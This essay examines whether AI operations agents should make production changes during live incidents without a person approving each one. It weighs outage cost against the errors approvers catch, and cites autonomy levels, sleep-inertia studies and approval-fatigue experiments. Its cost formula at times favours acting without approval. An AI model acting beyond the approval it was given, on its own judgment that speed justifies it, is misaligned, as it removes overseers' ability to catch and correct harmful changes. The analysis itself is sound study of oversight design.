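# Letting operations agents change production without approval during live incidents

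## Incidents, mitigations and the approval step

An operations agent is a system built on a large language model that investigates failures in live software services and can propose or make changes to them. Vendors also sell these systems as "SRE agents", after site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for the work of keeping large services running. Engineers call the live servers, programs and databases that users depend on "production", and they call a serious disruption there an "incident" or "outage". Companies that run such services usually keep an engineer on call day and night. When a service fails, monitoring software pages that engineer, who is responsible for restoring it.

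An agent can read the same logs and measurements as the on-call engineer, and it can start sooner if the engineer is asleep. Reading does little harm, but changing production is riskier and requires a separate permission, called write authority. The company running the service can grant this authority outright, grant it only for some changes, or require a person to approve each change.

### One incident, from alert to repair

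Suppose an online shop releases a new version of its checkout program at 02:50. The new version has a bug that makes it open database connections and not release them. By 02:57 the database has hardly any connections left, and one payment in five fails. At 03:00 the error rate passes a preset limit, and monitoring software raises an alert that pages the on-call engineer and starts the operations agent.

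The agent reads the checkout logs and compares the error graph with the list of recent changes. The errors began seven minutes after the release, and neighbouring services are healthy. At 03:04 the agent proposes rolling back to the previous version. The engineer acknowledges the page from her phone at 03:05. Google's engineers typically have five minutes to do this, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026). She reaches her laptop at 03:11, reads the proposal, checks that the release made no database change that the old version cannot handle, and approves at 03:14. By 03:19 the old version is running everywhere and payments go through. The agent watches the error rate for another ten minutes and closes the alert. In the morning a developer finds the faulty line of code, and a corrected version goes out at 15:00.

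Approval comes after diagnosis and before mitigation, the action that ends or reduces the harm to users. The approval delay was the ten minutes from 03:04 to 03:14. Time to mitigate was 19 minutes from the alert, or 22 from the first failed payments. The average of this time over many incidents is the mean time to mitigate (MTTM), which is hard to interpret without knowing the starting point used. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas distinguish MTTM from mean time to repair, which runs until the full fix. The shop's time to repair was about twelve hours.

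If the agent had held standing permission to roll back the checkout program, it could have started at 03:04. That would have been an unapproved action, meaning a change that no person specifically approved beforehand. The database would also have gone unchecked unless someone had already built that check into the software.

### Mitigation without a known cause

The shop's rollback worked hours before anyone knew about the faulty line. This is common in operations work, and it is the main reason an agent with an incomplete diagnosis might still help. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) uses the term for actions that help against many kinds of outage. Their most important characteristic, she writes, is that "You don't need to fully understand your outage to use it."

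Three such actions matter most here. Restarting stops a program and starts it again, which clears any bad state built up in memory. Adding capacity (also called scaling) starts more copies of a program or gives it a larger machine, so that the same traffic uses a smaller share of its capacity. Rolling back replaces the current version of a program or its configuration with an earlier one that worked. None of these actions requires identifying the bug. A restart frees leaked memory whichever function leaked it, and a rollback requires only reasonable grounds to think that the last release introduced the problem. *Microreboot* (Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2004) reports that rebooting cures a significant fraction of failures in large internet systems, even when their exact causes are unknown.

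*Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter of Google's reliability handbook, tells engineers to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause during a major outage and first get the system working as well as it can. It compares this to the training of novice pilots, who learn that their first responsibility in an emergency is to fly the airplane. The chapter also recommends saving logs and other evidence along the way. This matters for restarts, which can erase the state that would have explained the failure.

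Responders who act early have less evidence to go on. In *Dear researchers*, an appeal to academics, the reliability engineer Hochstein (2026) describes how responders undo changes merely because they coincide with the damage, which is much weaker evidence than a programmer would accept when debugging. His main example is an outage at the social network Bluesky in April 2026. *April 2026 Outage Post-Mortem* (Calabro, 2026) reports that the service was down intermittently for about half its users over some eight hours. A new internal service was sending requests with fifteen to twenty thousand items each, and every item opened its own network connection. The machines ran out of ports, the numbered endpoints that connections need, and this set off a chain of further failures. Calabro's team stopped the cycle of failures by making each connection use a random local address, which multiplied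 the available combinations of address and port. They did this before they had found the root cause, and removed the patch afterwards. But the patch was improvised code that did what no standard restart or rollback would have done, and someone presumably had to see that ports were running short before writing it.

Engineers mitigated nearly 80% of 152 serious incidents in Microsoft Teams without fixing code or configuration, according to a study by Ghosh, Shetty, Bansal and Nath that Satarin (2023) presents in *How to Fight Production Incidents?*. Rollbacks ended 22.4% of the incidents, infrastructure changes such as adding capacity or moving traffic elsewhere 21.1%, configuration fixes 13.2% and code fixes 7.9%. In *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, Microsoft's own summary of the study, Wang, Bansal and colleagues apply the 80% figure only to incidents caused by code or configuration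 bugs. Satarin's reading seems safer, because the breakdown he reproduces gives that figure for the whole set. Even when a configuration bug caused the incident, engineers rolled back in 47% of cases and corrected the configuration in 21%. The sample covers one product, and the study excluded about 35% of incidents because they lacked a complete postmortem, the written review that follows an outage.

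A second study, *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, by Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues, covers 156 serious incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language models for customers. Restarts, added capacity and rerouted traffic account for only 36 of them (23%), and hotfixes, meaning changes engineers made by hand to code or configuration, account for 44. In 75 incidents, nearly half, the engineers changed nothing because the problem was passing or fixed itself, and somebody only had to confirm this. Among the 81 incidents where they did change something, the share of standard actions is 44%, close to the Teams figure, although the categories do not match exactly and the second study has no separate one for rollback. Both studies were written by Microsoft employees about Microsoft's systems. They suggest that restarts, scaling, rerouting and rollbacks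 end a large minority of serious incidents, and that any agent with write authority needs to be good at recognizing when to change nothing.

Mitigation still requires some diagnosis. In Mace's example, an engineer moves traffic away from a copy of the service that broke after a new release, then sees the same errors half an hour later when the next copy receives the release. She needed to know that the problem was the release rather than the machine, but not which line of code was at fault. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in their paper on *STRATUS*, a research prototype of an agent for cloud systems, write that mitigation does not have to wait for root-cause analysis. For example, an operator can move work off a faulty machine without knowing which component has failed.

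### The agent's loop

*Effective Troubleshooting* describes the human procedure as a cycle. The engineer observes the system, forms hypotheses about what is wrong, and tests them by comparing them with more data or by changing the system in a controlled way and watching the result. Operations agents follow much the same cycle. The agent reads telemetry (the measurements and logs that a running system emits) and the record of recent changes and past incidents. It then forms one or more hypotheses, selects an action, and either carries it out or asks for approval, depending on its permissions. Afterwards it checks whether the service has recovered. If not, it repeats the cycle or hands over to a person.

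Microsoft gives an example in the documentation for its commercial agent. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a web application. The agent finds memory use at 94% after two hours of steady growth, sees no recent deployment, and retrieves a record of a similar incident that a restart resolved. It posts this evidence and recommends a restart, with buttons to approve or deny it. After approval, it restarts the application, finds memory use at 42%, and closes the incident. In autonomous mode, the agent follows the same steps without waiting for approval.

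So approval applies at only one point in the loop, when the agent moves from reading the system to changing it. Microsoft's agent runs read-only commands immediately in either mode. Chen and colleagues make the same separation in their prototype by dividing the work among several agents. The detection and diagnosis agents can issue only read commands, while the mitigation agent and another that undoes its failed attempts can change the system.

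The verifying step matters because first attempts can fail, even when approved. In a simulated outage described by Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, Google's command-line agent recommends a restart, and the engineer finds the plan solid and approves it, but the restart does not work. The agent then finds that this job is the only one failing on its cluster, which suggests that the fault lies in the job's program or configuration rather than the machines, and traces the problem to a recent configuration change. Approval shows that a competent person found the proposal reasonable on the evidence available at the time.

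The person approving a change can check whether current circumstances make it unsafe. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback that is generally safe but may be unsafe while the service is receiving a new configuration. The person can also check the diagnosis. In Hochstein's experience, current tools are hit-and-miss, and it is hard to tell from their output how far to trust them. That is a reason to have a person review the diagnosis, but an engineer who cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one at 3 a.m. will not catch many of the bad ones.

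### Agents, scripts and autoscalers

Software has changed production without human approval for decades, so an objection to unapproved change in itself would also apply to long-established systems. An autoscaler adds copies of a program when the load passes a threshold and removes them when it falls. Process supervisors restart programs that crash. On the platform that Ranganathan and colleagues studied, written procedures and health probes already automated part of the restarting and rerouting. Malesevic and Heiser note in *AI in SRE*, a post on Google's plans for operations agents, that the company has long used autonomous systems to manage production.

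The difference is that somebody wrote the autoscaler's rule, and somebody probably reviewed it, before any incident took place. The rule sets an action for when a measurement passes a given value, so people approved that pairing of condition and action once, in advance. An operations agent makes the pairing during the incident. Microsoft advertises this as the advantage over scripts, because the same symptom can lead to a restart in one case and added capacity in another, depending on what the investigation finds. But this also means nobody has seen the particular pairing before it takes effect. Malesevic and Heiser add that AI-based systems are "not always deterministic", so the same alert on another night may produce a different action. An engineer can work out what a script will do by reading its rule, but she has to estimate what an agent will do from its past behaviour.

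Microsoft's agent can also take a wider range of actions than an autoscaler, which can only scale. It can run nearly any command its owner has given it permission to run, except deletions and commands that touch stored credentials.

The autoscaler is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks. Malesevic and Heiser see no need to replace conventional automation that works. If companies keep such automation, the incidents left for agents will tend to be those for which no one has managed to write a reliable rule, and skipping approval is harder to justify there. Google's stated ambition is more modest, however. In *AI in SRE*, the white paper behind the post, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues want agents to take over routine and predictable incidents, such as local capacity shortages, and to leave novel ones to people.

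### Five levels of autonomy

The white paper also includes a scale for how much an agent may do alone. It divides incident response into five functions and assigns each to a person or to software.

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
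| L2, partial autonomy | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full autonomy | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

The entries follow the written definitions of Papapanagiotou and colleagues. Their own table differs slightly, labeling the approval column "Mitigate" and assigning monitoring to software even at L0.

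The shop's incident ran at L2. At L0 the engineer would have had to find the bad release herself. At L1 the agent would have told her that the release was the likely cause, and she would have typed the rollback command. At L3 the agent would have rolled back at 03:04, and the engineer might have received a notice. L4 differs from L3 if the rollback fails, because the agent then tries something else, reverses whatever made things worse, and keeps working on the incident until the service is stable. The boundary between L3 and L4 is blurred in practice, since Google's agent, AI Operator, already starts a new investigation when its first mitigation has not cleared the alert.

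Papapanagiotou and colleagues confine L3 to "specific, well-defined scenarios" and bounded actions, so an agent may restart one service at L3 but still have to ask before rolling back another. The natural unit for such permission is the action class, which is one kind of change on one kind of target, such as restarting a service that stores no data. In their scheme, L2 can be a temporary stage in which people learn whether the safety checks work, or a fallback when one of those checks fails.

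The only entry in the table that changes between L2 and L3 is the engineer's approval of each change, which L3 removes. Software already handles monitoring, investigation and execution at L2, and people still direct long responses at L3. Removing the approval avoids the delay it causes but lets through any errors the engineer would have caught. The question is which classes of action an operations agent should handle at L3, and what evidence would justify it.

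## What waiting for approval costs

The case for letting an agent act without approval starts with how little downtime a reliable service is allowed. Companies usually express this as an availability target, the percentage of time a service must work. Over 30 days, a target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of downtime, and a target of 99.99% allows about 4.3 minutes. Paging someone and waiting for them to approve a change can use up all 4.3 minutes.

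### The argument from speed

*Humans aren't fast enough for 4 9's*, a post by incident.io, which sells incident-management software, illustrates the problem with an invented outage at 3 a.m. A main database stops writing to disk. Monitoring confirms the fault after 15 seconds and pages an engineer a second later. One minute after that, she has logged in on her laptop. She finds the written procedure, reads it, checks that she has the right database, and at 03:04:00 enters the command that promotes a standby copy. The service is working again at 03:04:35, after 16 seconds more downtime than 99.99% availability allows in 30 days.

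Detection and the switch to the standby took 51 of the 275 seconds. The engineer accounted for the other 224, or 81%, although by the post's own account she made no mistake and got to her laptop faster than most people would. Other vendors assume longer waits. In *Unpopular opinion on fixing issues*, the founder of Shoreline, a company that sells incident automation, says it takes 10 to 15 minutes on average to get a problem to somebody and up to another hour to fix it. He gives no data for either figure. If they are even roughly right, a complete outage at night breaks a 99.99% target before the engineer has begun to work.

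Training and better procedures can do little to shorten the part of the delay that passes before anybody looks at the problem. An agent is already running. TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding* describes an ideal in which the agent finds the fault, tests a fix and rolls it out "before anyone reaches for their laptop", and a person reads about it in the morning. The article calls this aspirational for many teams. But if an engineer approves 95 of an agent's 100 proposals unchanged, users in those 95 incidents waited for an approval that made no difference to the fix, and engineers lost sleep over the ones that happened at night.

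The strictest targets are still a poor argument for agents. The incident.io post says that AI remediation also takes too long for a four-minute allowance, since the system still has to reason, write a change, test it and release it. It recommends automatic failover, backup suppliers and circuit breakers, which stop sending requests to a failing component, and using the language model for diagnosis. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the agents that gather background on a new alert about two minutes, which is nearly half of the 4.32 minutes, before anyone has chosen an action. Some outages can't be fixed by either an engineer or an agent. In January 2025 incident.io missed its monthly target because a Google messaging service it depended on was down for about seven minutes.

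Approval delay matters more at somewhat looser targets, where an agent has time to investigate and act. The shop's engineer took ten minutes from proposal to approval. In a total outage, a delay of that length uses the following share of the allowance:

| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days | Share used by a ten-minute approval delay |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | 23% |
| 99.95% | 21.6 minutes | 46% |
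| 99.99% | 4.32 minutes | 231% |

A partial outage uses the allowance more slowly if the company counts failed requests instead of minutes. In the shop's incident, one payment in five failed for 22 minutes. With steady traffic, that equals 4.4 minutes of total outage, just over the allowance for 99.99%. Without the wait for the engineer's approval, it would have been 2.4 minutes, which is within the allowance. Against a 99.9% target, the same wait would have raised use of the month's allowance from about 6% to about 10%, which few companies would consider urgent.

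### How quickly people respond

Google's *Being On-Call*, another chapter of the company's reliability handbook, gives typical response targets of five minutes for user-facing services and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. It bases the need for speed on the same arithmetic. A 99.99% target allows about 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, so the on-call engineer has to react within minutes. Faster response costs more. According to Great Circle's *How often should your engineers be on call* (2018), Google paid engineers 33% of their normal rate for out-of-hours time on a 30-minute rotation and 66% on a five-minute one.

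These targets are for when an engineer should be available, which may be well before she has decided anything. The best measurements come from *What does good incident management look like?*, a benchmark report that incident.io compiled from more than 100,000 of its customers' incidents. It measures the time from the first alert to the first message a person sends in the incident's chat channel. The company calls this "time to mobilize" and argues that it includes more of the delay than time to acknowledgement does, since an engineer can acknowledge a page from bed. The median was 4.1 minutes at companies with fewer than 250 employees, 4.4 at mid-sized ones and 4.7 at those with 1,000 or more.

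Responders took nearly twice as long to mobilize for overnight incidents. The chart's scale ends at 400 seconds, so the typical overnight time is probably below seven minutes. The vendors' figure of 10 to 15 minutes therefore looks high for a typical case, though it may be realistic for worse ones. At the median company, the first person on call missed 16 or 17% of escalations, and the page went to someone else. The delay in those cases includes both the paging system's wait for the first person and the second person's response time.

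The measure overstates response time when an engineer starts debugging without writing to anybody, and understates it when she types "looking" from her phone before starting work. All the companies are customers of incident.io, which sells a product meant to speed up response. The median also hides the long waits that do the most damage to an availability target.

At the median company in the same report, 23% of pages arrive overnight. The argument for skipping approval to save time focuses mostly on these pages. When the others arrive, the engineer is probably awake, though she may be in a meeting or on a train.

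Some of the time before an action also goes into necessary work. Companies in the benchmark took a median of 13 to 20 minutes, depending on size, from the first alert to confirming that an incident was real. They received between 11 and 34 alerts for every incident they accepted as genuine. An agent with standing permission would also have to judge which alerts to ignore, and it would save the full 13 to 20 minutes only if it could do so immediately.

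A company can shorten the wait without giving up approval. Google recommends splitting on-call duty between offices in different time zones so that nobody works nights. With two people on call at all times, Google puts the minimum at eight engineers for a team at one site and six per site for a team at two, so the two-site team needs at least four more. Large companies can afford this more easily than small ones, where an agent that needs approval at night may well have to wait for an engineer to wake up.

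### Decisions made just after waking

An engineer woken at night may also make worse decisions than she would during the day because of sleep inertia, the temporary impairment of alertness and performance after waking. If it is severe, approval at 3 a.m. still takes time but provides a weaker check.

*A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023), a review of the research for on-call work, reports that impairment from sleep inertia is greatest immediately after waking. It is worse for people who were in deep sleep, who were short of sleep beforehand, or who wake between about 3 and 5 a.m. on a normal schedule. Studies disagree on how long it lasts. Kovac and colleagues cite results from a few minutes to two hours, while a literature review for the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) reports zero to 35 minutes.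 *Time course of sleep inertia dissipation in human performance and alertness* (1999) describes the impairment as fading asymptotically, so part of the disagreement may come from how small a deficit each researcher still counts.

The practical advice conflicts with on-call targets. *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (Sleep Research Society, 2023) recommends waiting at least 20 minutes after waking before making an important decision. The shop's engineer approved the rollback 14 minutes after the page, and an engineer on a five-minute rotation would be expected to start well before the 20 minutes are up. The alarm itself may not make people alert enough. Wright, a researcher whose team tested nine healthy volunteers on a maths test they had practised hundreds of times, warns in a University of Colorado Boulder account that motivation alone may not be enough to overcome sleep inertia.

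In experiments, the size of the effect looks less alarming. In *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013) tested eleven people repeatedly over four hours and found that attention, working memory and mental addition all suffered immediately after waking. In *Evaluate the effectiveness of cognitive stimulation and physiological dynamization on sleep inertia*, Beauchamps, Sauvet and colleagues (2026) divided 42 people into three groups, including a control group. They tested everyone after an ordinary night, and again after three hours of sleep that followed a night with none. After the short sleep, the control group's reactions were 39 milliseconds slower five minutes after waking than at 55 minutes, and 49 milliseconds slower at 15 minutes. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally a large effect. The control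 group also had two more lapses (responses that took longer than half a second) at five minutes. After an ordinary night, it showed no significant slowing at five or 15 minutes.

That trial is weak evidence about approving a rollback. Each group had only 14 people, the participants woke at 7 a.m., and the task was to press a button when a signal appeared. Nobody reading a proposal would notice a 49-millisecond delay. The lapses are more worrying, because a briefly inattentive engineer could miss the line about the release changing the database. But we can't tell how often that would happen from two extra lapses in a test lasting a few minutes.

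*Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (Frech, Häusser and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison. It studied anchoring, the tendency to keep a judgment close to a number one has just seen. The experiment randomly assigned 104 students and staff to receive a phone call between 2:30 and 4:00, either a.m. or p.m., and then to answer questions online straight away. Some questions supplied a number, such as the opening price in a negotiation, and asked for an estimate or a counteroffer. An agent's proposal could influence an engineer in a similar way, because she sees it before she has formed her own answer.

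The night group was much sleepier than the day group (5.25 against 3.21 on a seven-point scale, d = 1.59) and reported making less effort. But its answers were no closer to the supplied numbers, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference between the groups. The supplied numbers significantly influenced answers in seven of the eight tasks that used them. If the result carries over to live incidents, an engineer may rely too heavily on the agent's suggestion, but no more at night than during the day.

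This result may not carry over, because guessing the population of Rome requires no search for a hidden conflict and a wrong guess harms nobody. Frech and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which junior officers, woken for a simulated crisis, made markedly worse decisions than a daytime group. Reviewing a finished proposal probably falls between these tasks in difficulty, though none of these experiments tested it. It should be harder than guessing a number but easier than working out from raw logs what has failed.

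Stress can have a similar effect at any hour. Google warns that on-call engineers under pressure tend to fall back on habit. If an outside system caused the same alert three times in a week, an engineer will be tempted to blame it the fourth time without checking. A proposal that names the same cause would make it even easier to skip the check.

Sleep inertia therefore weakens the case for approval somewhat, but does not settle the matter. If an unapproved action fails, the company may still have to wake the same engineer. She would be just as groggy, and diagnosing a system that the agent has already changed is harder than reading a proposal. Kovac and colleagues suggest delaying non-urgent work by 30 minutes after waking, and using checklists and double-checks for critical tasks. A short list of conditions beside the approve button, such as whether the release altered the database, would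 serve as a checklist and add little time. To delay non-urgent work, the company would have to specify in advance which proposals can wait.

### What faster diagnosis proves

The firmest published evidence on speed comes from Google and concerns diagnosis, which comes before approval. When an engineer declares an incident, one system suggests a single likely cause and a way to verify it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that this cut mean time to mitigate by 10% in an A/B test, which compares incidents with and without the assistance. A second system, the investigation dashboard, collects relevant graphs and past incidents and runs automated checks for particular products. They credit it with cutting mitigation time by roughly 44% on the incidents it supports.

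Both figures come from an operator reporting on its own tools. The white paper gives no sample sizes, margins of error or average times in minutes, and it does not say when its measurements start. It also does not mention an A/B test for the dashboards. The restriction to supported incidents also matters, because product teams build the automated checks, presumably for failures they already understand. The 10% figure is more trustworthy, and the 44% may be what good tooling achieves on familiar problems.

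In both cases a person still approved the mitigation, so the figures measure the benefit of faster diagnosis, not of letting an agent act without approval. The white paper says that AI Operator, the agent that carries out mitigations, has run on thousands of incidents, but it gives no figure for mean time to mitigate with it.

Faster diagnosis makes approval a larger share of the time to mitigation. At the shop, the agent proposed the rollback four minutes after the alert, and the ten-minute approval delay made up more than half of the 19 minutes to mitigation. If diagnosis had taken 20 minutes and nothing else had changed, approval would have been ten minutes out of 35. The approval delay would probably have been shorter, though, because the engineer gets out of bed while the agent works.

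The overlap can be written as a formula. Let A be the time from the alert to the agent's proposal, H the time from the alert until the engineer is at a screen and ready to read, and R the time she needs to read and decide. If monitoring pages her at the moment of the alert, then

approval delay = max(0, H − A) + R.

At the shop, the agent took 4 minutes to reach its proposal (A), and the engineer took 11 minutes to wake up and log in (H) and 3 to read the proposal (R), so approval added 10 minutes. If the agent had taken 13 minutes, the engineer would already have been waiting, and approval would have added only the 3 minutes of reading. Standing permission therefore saves more time when the agent is fast, because it avoids most of the wait for a person to wake up and log in.

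The formula changes if the company waits to page its engineer until the agent has a proposal. H then starts at the proposal, and the approval delay becomes H + R, or 14 minutes with the shop's numbers. The same agent and engineer can produce a delay of three minutes or 14, depending on the agent's speed and when the page goes out. Paging late spares the engineer alerts that the agent can dismiss by itself, but users wait longer when the agent needs her.

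### Thirteen minutes at Kiro

Approval may account for little of the delay when an incident happens at night. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates failures in Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. At 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday, an alarm went off because responses from one of the models behind the product were stalling partway through. Monitoring opened a ticket, and the agent began to investigate. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds, it had posted a diagnosis with the evidence and a recommended next step, and the on-call engineer replied with one sentence.

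None of those 13 minutes and 35 seconds was approval delay, so letting the agent change production without approval would not have saved any of that time. A total outage of that length would use up three times the 30-day downtime allowance for 99.99% availability. Somarouthu's timeline ends when the diagnosis reaches the ticket, so it doesn't show how long the engineer took to reply or when users stopped seeing stalled responses. Any approval delay came later, and its length is unknown.

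The engineer also had a real decision to make. The agent had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or a capacity problem, and Somarouthu gives the engineer's reply as "file the escalation" or "address the production bug". Escalating passes the problem to another team, and addressing the bug means working on the fault itself. Neither reply names a restart, a rollback or added capacity that the agent could have carried out while the engineer slept. The Kiro team mostly limits its agent to reading, so the case offers little evidence of what standing permission would have saved. It is also a single incident, chosen by a team that sells the tool it used. Somarouthu's claim that no human investigation would have started at that hour is plausible for this team, but an engineer on a five-minute rotation would have been at work well before 2:46.

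None of these sources measures the approval delay on its own. The benchmark report measures how soon people show up, the sleep experiments measure how well they perform, and Google's test measures the benefit of a better starting point. The claim that removing approval would substantially shorten outages is inferred from all three, and the inference is reasonable for a fast agent working at night.

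A company could measure the delay with two timestamps, one for the proposal and one for the decision. It would need an experiment to learn how removing the delay affects the time to mitigate. For a single action class, it could randomly let the agent act at once in half of the incidents and require approval in the rest. Google has enough incidents for such a test, as its A/B comparison of hypotheses shows. Comparing the incidents AI Operator handles alone with those that need approval could mislead, because Papapanagiotou and colleagues let the agent act alone only in minor incidents, which may be easier to end. The experiment would also have to include every incident in which the first action failed or did damage, since a few long outages could outweigh saving ten minutes in many other incidents.

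## When acting at once is worth the risk

A company can weigh the minutes saved by skipping approval against the errors an engineer would have caught by putting both in money. For each action class it needs six estimates:

- q, the chance that the proposed action works
- p, the chance that it leaves the service worse than before (the harmful-action rate among proposals)
- c, the cost of the outage per minute
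- T, the approval delay in minutes
- H, the average cost of a harmful action
- d, the share of harmful proposals that the approver would reject

### The break-even point

If the proposed action works, acting at once ends the outage T minutes earlier than asking would. This happens with probability q, so acting at once saves q·c·T per proposal on average. Asking saves money only when the proposal is harmful and the approver rejects it, which makes approval worth d·p·H. The harmful proposals that she would have let through go ahead either way and cancel out. Acting at once is therefore better when

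q·c·T > d·p·H.

Suppose a rollback works 70% of the time and does harm 5% of the time. The outage costs $1,000 a minute, approval takes 12 minutes, a harmful rollback costs $240,000, and the approver catches 60% of the harmful ones. Acting at once saves an expected 0.7 × $1,000 × 12 = $8,400 in downtime, while waiting for approval saves an expected 0.6 × 0.05 × $240,000 = $7,200 in harm. The agent should therefore act without approval, which comes out ahead by $1,200. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of harm exceeds about 5.8%, which is $8,400 / (0.6 × $240,000).

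These figures are invented, and fairly small changes to them reverse the result. Each row below the first changes one number and keeps the rest.

| Case | Value of acting at once | Value of approval | Break-even p | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $8,400 | $7,200 | 5.8% | Act |
| Approval takes 5 minutes | $3,500 | $7,200 | 2.4% | Ask |
| Harm costs $480,000 | $8,400 | $14,400 | 2.9% | Ask |
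| Approver catches 90% | $8,400 | $10,800 | 3.9% | Ask |
| Approver catches 20% | $8,400 | $2,400 | 17.5% | Act |

It might make sense to give an agent standing permission to do a rollback at 3 a.m. but require approval for the same rollback at 3 p.m., when an engineer can answer within five minutes.

A company that doesn't know what a minute of downtime costs may still be able to use the formula by comparing minutes instead of dollars. At $1,000 a minute, $240,000 is four hours of outage. If a wrong action only makes the same outage last longer, the company can compare the 8.4 minutes saved by acting at once with the 7.2 minutes avoided by waiting for approval. This doesn't work when the action turns a partial outage into a total one or destroys data, because the minutes after the action then cost more than the minutes before it.

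The formula also assumes that the approver never rejects a good proposal. If she wrongly rejected one in ten, and each mistake prolonged the outage by another 30 minutes, the value of acting at once would rise to $10,500. But the formula overstates the value of acting at once by assuming that the approver can only say yes or no, when a good engineer who sees a poor proposal may think of a better one. It also treats every minute of outage as equally costly and leaves out the engineer's lost sleep and the quarter of proposals that neither help nor harm.

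### Pilots, drivers and the cost of hesitation

Human-factors researchers studied this trade-off well before language models existed. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, give a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the benefits of right decisions and harms of wrong ones.

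In the approval problem, the failure to be detected is a harmful proposal. An approver who catches 60% of harmful proposals has a miss rate of 40%, and the break-even formula assumes she never rejects a good one. When the agent acts at once, nobody is checking, so the miss rate is 100%. Sheridan and Parasuraman treat the losses and benefits as the same whoever decides, but the break-even formula must also count the outage minutes that pass while a human decides.

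Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a problem from his earlier work on aircraft in which time matters most. If an engine fails while a plane is accelerating down the runway, the pilot should brake if the plane is below a speed called V1, and otherwise take off and then make an emergency landing. The pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide, and start to brake. Inagaki's model includes false alerts, pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and losses from wrong or late decisions. By comparing expected losses, he proves that neither pilot nor computer should always hold authority. The pilot should decide when the plane is well below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate. At speeds in between, who should decide depends on the situation.

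This result suggests that permission to act during an outage should depend on how fast the situation is getting worse, as well as on the kind of action. If a database will stop when its disk fills up in four minutes, a proposal to add storage is useless after a 12-minute wait, so a constant c describes this case badly. Many outages don't have such a deadline. A constant c describes the shop's failing checkout reasonably well, because the failure cost about as much in its tenth minute as in its second, and a rollback was still possible when the engineer reached her laptop.

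Inagaki also considered leaving the pilot in charge and improving the display. An "Engine failure" message means the pilot should abort takeoff before V1 but continue after it, so he proposed showing "Go" or "Abort" instead. In experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, better displays alone led to less accurate decisions than switching authority between pilot and computer. An engineer with three minutes to read a proposal might gain more from a good display than a pilot with two seconds.

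A later model makes the case for acting even more directly. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, consider a driver who has not reacted when the car ahead brakes hard. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes. Either way it must first recognize the danger and notice that the driver is doing nothing. A warning then prevents the accident only if the driver responds, so

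P(prevented by warning) = P(prevented by braking) × P(driver responds).

The last factor cannot exceed one, so automatic braking is always at least as good as a warning at preventing accidents. False alarms are equally likely under either design, but they do more damage when the computer brakes. A driver who sees a clear road can ignore a false warning, while a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end collision.

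An agent's proposal is like a car's collision warning, and an unapproved action is like automatic braking. The comparison favors requiring approval if the engineer can recognize a false alarm as easily as a driver can. But the engineer usually can't see the problem directly, as a driver can see the road, and may have to judge the proposal by evidence the agent selected.

### How many harmful proposals an approver catches

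The 60% in the example was a guess, and evidence from other settings suggests it may be too high. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without checking them enough. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied a task similar to the approval step. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, either because an instruction had incompatible goals or because the plane's automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots had to notice the conflict and refuse consent.

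In Olson and Sarter's study, pilots often failed to detect conflicts, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the conflict lay in how the automation would carry out an instruction, and they were most likely to miss these conflicts when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next. An engineer could make the same mistake with a rollback if it also reversed a configuration change that she had forgotten was part of the release.

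People who approve many requests can also stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code, the company's programming agent, can ask its user before running a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not show carelessness.

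In an experiment described in the same post, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, a model that reviews each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline as sessions grew longer.

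With d at 13.6%, approval in the rollback example would be worth $1,632 instead of $7,200, and the break-even p would rise from 5.8% to about 26%. But there are good reasons not to use 13.6% directly. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so a bad command could not harm their own projects. An on-call engineer is responsible for the service and may see one or two proposals in a night rather than 50.

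A proposed mitigation is more like a plan than a single command, since it comes with a diagnosis and reasons. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents and only 3% of individual permission requests, so people evidently do read some things before approving them. But the 39% isn't an estimate of d, because nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were harmful or how many harmful plans were approved.

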